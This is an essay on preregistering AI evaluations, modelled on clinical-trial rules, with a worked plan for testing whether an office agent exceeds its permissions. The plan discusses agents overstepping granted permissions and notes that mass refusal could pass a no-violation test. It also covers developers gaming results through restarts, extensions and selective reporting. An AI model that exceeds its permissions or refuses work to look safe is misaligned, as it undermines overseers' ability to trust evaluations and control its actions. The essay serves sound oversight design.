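The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend blinding the people who grade the work in an uplift study by removing anything that identifies a participant's group, shuffling the order of the work and using graders who have no other role in the study. Participants will know whether they have an AI model, so researchers usually cannot blind them and need to say so. Vaccaro cites evidence that the judgements of grader models can depend on the order of the answers and on the version of the grader. Testers can check a grader by mixing in answers whose correct score they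 know.

Who pays for a study also matters. The CONSORT document cites a review in which industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies. In another analysis, trials at high risk of influence from an industry funder exaggerated treatment effects by 12% (95% interval 3% to 19%). An AI developer that writes, runs, scores and publishes its own evaluation can influence every stage.

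### Missing results and abandoned studies

Trial teams are supposed to report every endpoint they planned, so that readers see the failures as well as the successes. A developer could do the same with a table that lists each registered test with its result, or the reason it has none. Vaccaro applies this rule to robustness checks too, so a researcher who plans to test three models has to report all three.

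Developers run far more tests than a trial has endpoints, many of them automatic checks during training, and publishing every result would make the important ones hard to find. A duty to publish could instead cover only the tests that support a public claim. Developers would have to name those tests before running them, because otherwise they could choose them after seeing the results.

A registry also reveals studies that would otherwise disappear. The World Health Organization asks trial teams to post their main results within 12 months of finishing, although many results remain unavailable. A registry of AI evaluations would list abandoned tests and why they were abandoned. If one had covered Chatbot Arena, each of Meta's 27 private versions would have had an entry, and readers could have allowed for Meta's selection among them.

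Such a registry would be harder to police than a medical one. Ethics committees, hospitals and patients all know that a trial took place, but people outside the company may never learn of an evaluation. A twelve-month deadline is too long for a developer that releases several models a year. A better deadline would be the day the model goes on sale or the day the developer abandons it, whichever comes first.

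### Outside monitors and provisional approval

A data monitoring committee is a small group that looks at a trial's accumulating results while everyone else remains blind to them. It can recommend stopping the trial if patients are being harmed, and it keeps people who want the trial to succeed from seeing the data early. Under SPIRIT, a team describes the committee's members, conflicts of interest and independence from the sponsor, or explains why the trial does not need a committee.

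For an AI evaluation, a similar panel could keep custody of the tasks, see the raw results and halt the test if an agent started doing damage. The panel would need access to unreleased models and time to examine them, and commercial schedules allow little of either. McCaslin and colleagues suggest some less demanding substitutes. They want reports to state how long testers had to interpret the results before release, and to describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant. For details too dangerous to publish, they recommend that an independent body read the full account and add its own statement to the report.

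Japan gave Stemirac provisional approval with a deadline, an arrangement that forces a company to replace weak early evidence. A developer could similarly limit an agent's users or permissions until it passed a confirmatory test. Evidence would arrive much faster than in medicine, because an agent may complete more tasks in a day than most trials have patients.

The threat of withdrawal is weaker for AI models, however. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so nobody can recall the model. With other models, the developer may have moved on to a successor by the deadline. The penalty for a failed test would have to carry over to the next model, for example by barring the developer from releasing it on the same provisional terms.

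### A registration worked through

Suppose a developer has an agent that does office work and wants to claim that it exceeds its permissions in at most 1% of tasks. It might register this plan:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | One exact model version, with its instructions, tools and safeguards. Any update needs a new registration |
| Tasks | 300 unrelated office tasks, each run once, drawn at random from a pool held by an outside body |
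| Reserve | 150 more tasks from the same pool, for use only if a fault spoils a run |
| Primary endpoint | Whether the agent opens, changes or sends anything outside its written permissions, even if it later undoes the action |
| Scoring | Two outside scorers read the full record of actions, and a third settles disagreements. Nobody else sees a score until all 300 tasks are finished |
| Refusals | A refusal counts as no violation, but more than 15 refusals void the test, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules |
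| Success criterion | No violations in 300 tasks |
| Stopping rule | Run all 300 tasks, even after a violation |
| Pilot runs | 60 tasks, four versions of the instructions and two violations. None of the 60 tasks is in the pool |
| Publication | Within 14 days of the last task, whatever the result |

If the agent's true violation rate were 1%, it would get through 300 independent tasks without a violation 0.99³⁰⁰ of the time, or 4.9%. Zero violations therefore supports the claim that the true rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, which agrees with the 3/*n* rule. With one violation, the observed rate is only 0.33%, but the upper limit rises to nearly 1.6%. The claim then fails because the test has not ruled out a true rate above 1%, although the true rate may be lower.

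A small test with a strict criterion will often fail a good agent. The developer can register a larger test that allows a few violations and still keep the risk of a false success at 5%:

| Tasks | Violations allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 1,049 | 5 | over 99% | 57% | 5% |

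A developer that is confident in its agent has good reason to run the larger test, but it has to choose the size beforehand. Suppose it registers 300 tasks, sees one violation and extends the test to 473, hoping for no more violations. If such extensions are allowed, an agent with a true violation rate of 1% would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 4.9%.

The calculation also assumes that the scorers notice every violation. If they miss one in five, finding no violations in 300 tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.24%, and the developer would need about 373 tasks to support its claim. The developer could estimate how many violations the scorers miss by planting some known ones in the records.

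### A fault after 120 tasks

After 120 tasks, an engineer discovers that the recording software has been losing everything the agent did on shared drives. The developer pauses the test and adds a dated entry to the amendment log. The entry describes the fault, lists the affected tasks and names everyone who has seen a score. The plan lets only the outside scorers see scores, so they are the only people named.

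If a backup contains the missing actions, the scorers can review all 120 records again. Otherwise the 120 tasks cannot count as clean, because the agent may have exceeded its permissions without leaving a record. Excluding them would leave 180 tasks, and even with zero violations in those, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 1.65%, which is too high. The developer therefore repairs the software and replaces all 120 with tasks from the reserve.

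If the scorers had already found a violation among the 120, it would still count and the claim would fail, because this fault can hide violations but not create them. A different fault might call for a different decision. If the software had given the agent the wrong list of permissions, for example, the agent might have broken rules it never received. The developer would then exclude all 120 results, good and bad, and publish them separately.

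Whoever decides to discard results must not know the scores. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has a 70% chance of at least one violation in its first 120 tasks. A developer who found an excuse to start again whenever that happened would raise the agent's chance of passing from 4.9% to 8.3% if allowed one restart. Unlimited restarts would raise it to 16%, because only a violation in the last 180 tasks could then make the agent fail.

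### Objections to registering AI evaluations

Models may change too fast for safeguards designed for trials that last years. This is a serious problem for uplift studies, which may finish after the model they tested has been replaced. It matters less for automated tests, because writing a plan like the one above takes hours or days. A developer could also register a standing plan that uses the same pool of tasks and criteria for every release, changing only the version name. If the model changes during a test, the results from before and after the change are for different products.

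Elicitation is harder to fit into a fixed plan because testers have to adapt their prompts as they learn what works. They can try any method on practice tasks in an exploratory stage, then freeze the best one and apply it to new tasks in a confirmatory stage. Vaccaro's template also allows changes that follow a rule written in advance. In her example, researchers give a model 500 more tokens of context if it scores under 20% in a pilot, and switch to harder questions if it scores over 90%.

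Freezing the method would be a mistake if it let a developer ignore later discoveries. Suppose a model fails every task in the confirmatory stage, and the next day someone finds a prompt that makes it succeed at one of them. The claim that the model cannot do that task is now false, even if the developer followed the plan. A late discovery can therefore overturn a claim of safety, but a developer cannot use one to restore a safety claim that failed its test.

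Publishing test questions in a registry would let developers train on them and might give dangerous information to others. A developer can avoid both problems with a sealed registration, which means depositing the full plan with an outside body and publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. SPIRIT similarly tells clinical trial teams to put certain details of the randomisation in a separate document that the staff who enrol patients cannot see.

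The public registry would need to show how many plans each developer had sealed and when each plan was due to be opened. Otherwise, a developer could seal several plans and open only the one that worked.

Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because low cost removes the main obstacle to repeating an experiment until it gives a good result. Some researchers doubt the value of registration when anyone can repeat an experiment cheaply, and she quotes economists who see little benefit in registering one that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Publishing the code lets others repeat the final experiment, but it does not reveal earlier attempts. Outsiders also could not repeat a test that used an unreleased model or a secret set of tasks.

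The best-supported worry is that registration will turn into box-ticking. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, which found that trials in journals endorsing CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in other journals. But the review could not show that endorsement caused the difference, and a complete report can still describe a bad trial. The Neuro-Cells team filled in the registration form without saying what would count as success.

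AI registries could refuse entries that lack a threshold, and they could pay someone to compare each report with its plan. The *Principles and Guidelines* reserve a higher level of credibility for studies that an independent party has checked in this way. But the document's length is a drawback, since it contains 33 guidelines and discourages adopting only some of them because they depend on each other. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. For routine tests before a release, a single page that someone checks would probably do more good than the full set.

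### The dispute over perplexity

Someone has to choose the primary measure before registration can fix it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together, which raised the question of how to measure their speed. On 22 November Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

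Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen before, and lower is better. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's internal source code. If that is a natural logarithm, the perplexity is about 2.7, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

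The measure has some advantages. Developers already calculate it during training, and it changes smoothly, without the sudden jumps of a pass-or-fail test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as a good candidate for one such metric and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors.

But perplexity is what medicine calls a surrogate endpoint, a measure used because it is easier to obtain than the outcome researchers care about. A drug trial may measure blood pressure when the aim is to prevent strokes, and a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing strokes. People are worried about what a model can do, which depends on later training and how long the model can reason, as well as on how well it predicts source code.

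Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate the size of that gap. Among reasoning models with published weights, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose at 52% of the usual pace when perplexity stayed the same (95% interval 35% to 75%). If other models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially once a limit exists. Developers would then put more effort into methods the limit doesn't restrict, such as later training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, so the true effect could be smaller still.

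Even if everyone accepted perplexity as an endpoint, they would still have to define it. OpenAI measured it on its own private source code, so other companies cannot repeat the measurement. If OpenAI published the code, they could train on it. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the perplexity per token. As with the eight definitions of "further bleeding", two companies could report the same endpoint and mean different things. The choice of text may matter less than expected, since Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other training data.

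OpenAI already knew its own models' scores when it proposed the measure, so its choice was not blind. Developers could reduce the problem by agreeing on several measures and treating a model as within the limit only if it passes all of them. A developer would then gain less by gaming any one measure, although a larger number of harmless models would be wrongly treated as over the limit.

### Who could require registration

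Medical journals made registration normal by requiring it. AI conferences and funding agencies could do the same for academic work. Vaccaro suggests that conferences at least ask authors whether they registered a study and, if not, why. But AI developers publish evaluation reports on their own websites, so they don't need a journal to accept them.

A government could make registration a condition of selling a model. A regulator that can block dangerous models could do so more fairly if it and the developer had both recorded what counted as dangerous before either saw the results.

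If developers needed approval before each release, the regulator could ask for the dated plan with the application. Government evaluators working inside an AI company could also check the amendment log and the abandoned tests themselves.

The European Union may be able to do something similar without a new law. Tests for dangerous capabilities are already a key part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as McCaslin and colleagues note. Following this voluntary code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to send a report to the EU's AI Office before release. The office could also receive their sealed plans before testing begins and compare them with the reports, without making dangerous details public.
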